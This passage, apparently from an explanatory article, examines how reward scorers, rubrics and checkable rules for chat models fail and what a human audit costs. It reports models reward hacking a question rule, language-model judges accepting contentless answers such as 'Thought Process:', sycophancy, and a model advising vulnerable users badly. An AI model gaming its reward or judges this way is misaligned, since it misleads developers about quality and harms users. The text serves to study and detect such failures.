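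Cieślak and Łubiński saw this with a model that answered maths problems. The figure for a scorer that checked the answers' format fell from 0.92 to 0.51, though the scorer could still detect wrongly formatted answers almost perfectly. A developer might respond by retraining the scorer on the model's new outputs, but these contain few formatting mistakes to learn from. In a separate test with heart-recording data, retraining a scorer to predict overall success on new outputs made it worse at its own task in every comparison. Cieślak and Łubiński don't claim that any company follows exactly this procedure. They recommend testing each scorer on the mistake it is meant to catch and keeping old examples of that mistake in its training and test data. For the question detector, that means keeping plenty of replies without a question.

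### Rubrics and checkable rules

Some developers now replace a single quality score with a rubric, a list of criteria written for each request. For a user whose dog has died, a rubric might require the reply to acknowledge the loss, stay on the subject and ask at most one question. A language model scores the reply on each criterion, and a program adds up the scores.

Marking each criterion separately makes reward hacking easier to detect. If the total rises because the model now always asks exactly one question, while the mark for acknowledging the loss stays flat, the developer can see where the gain came from. A rubric can also include conditions that a word count can't express, such as whether a question follows from what the user said. But a language model still does the marking, and such judges have accepted answers with no content, such as "Thought Process:". Criteria can also stop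 helping to tell the current model's replies apart. Cieślak and Łubiński cite 2026 work in which many of the criteria had become "saturated or dead" in this way.

A checkable rule, such as a limit on repeated sentences, avoids errors of judgement because a program applies it the same way every time. Such rules work well in maths, where people mostly want a correct final answer. In chat, a rule captures much less of what people want. The question rule is checkable, but a model still learned to satisfy it with one question. Success with checkable rewards in maths is therefore weak evidence that they would do better than rubrics in conversation.

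For chat, it makes sense to use rules for limits and rubrics for content. A rule can stop the bot from asking the same question twice, and a rubric can check whether the question was worth asking. Both still need the seven steps. Tests like the sycophancy tests that OpenAI promised after the GPT-4o update are also useful, but they only find problems that someone has thought of.

### What an audit costs and what it can miss

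Moskovitz and colleagues needed ten training runs to find targets for two metrics on a small model. Each run took 8 to 10 hours on one graphics processor, or 80 to 100 hours in all. They also tested a search that adjusts the targets during a single run of about 20 hours, but it still needs repeated measurements of true quality, which for chat have to come from people. Large searches take more computing time. For example, Coste and colleagues used about 700 processor-hours to generate and score 12,500 replies to each of 1,000 prompts.

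Plotting human ratings at six levels of one metric, with 100 conversations per level, and then having 145 people chat with both the trained and the base model takes 890 conversations. Few developers would repeat that after every small change. They could rerun the first two steps and the held-out measures each time, and save the full study for a new base model, a new reward or a public release.

Even a full audit will miss some problems. Ratings after a ten-minute chat can't show whether people still want to talk to the bot a month later, or whether the bot has made them dependent on it. An average can hide harm to a small group, as it did when Williams and colleagues' model gave bad advice only to vulnerable users. Developers can look for such harm by sampling each group's conversations separately, but only if they know which groups to check. An audit of a small model may also miss an exploit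 that a more capable one would find.

Finally, choosing a model by its audit results is also a form of optimisation. Suppose a developer trains 20 equally good versions and releases the one with the highest human rating. By chance alone, the winner's rating will average about 1.9 standard errors above its true value. With the standard errors of 0.2 to 0.3 in Saleh's thesis, that is an apparent gain of roughly 0.4 to 0.6 points, more than VHRL's 0.22-point lead over its base model. To find out whether the gain is real, the developer needs new people to rate the winner.
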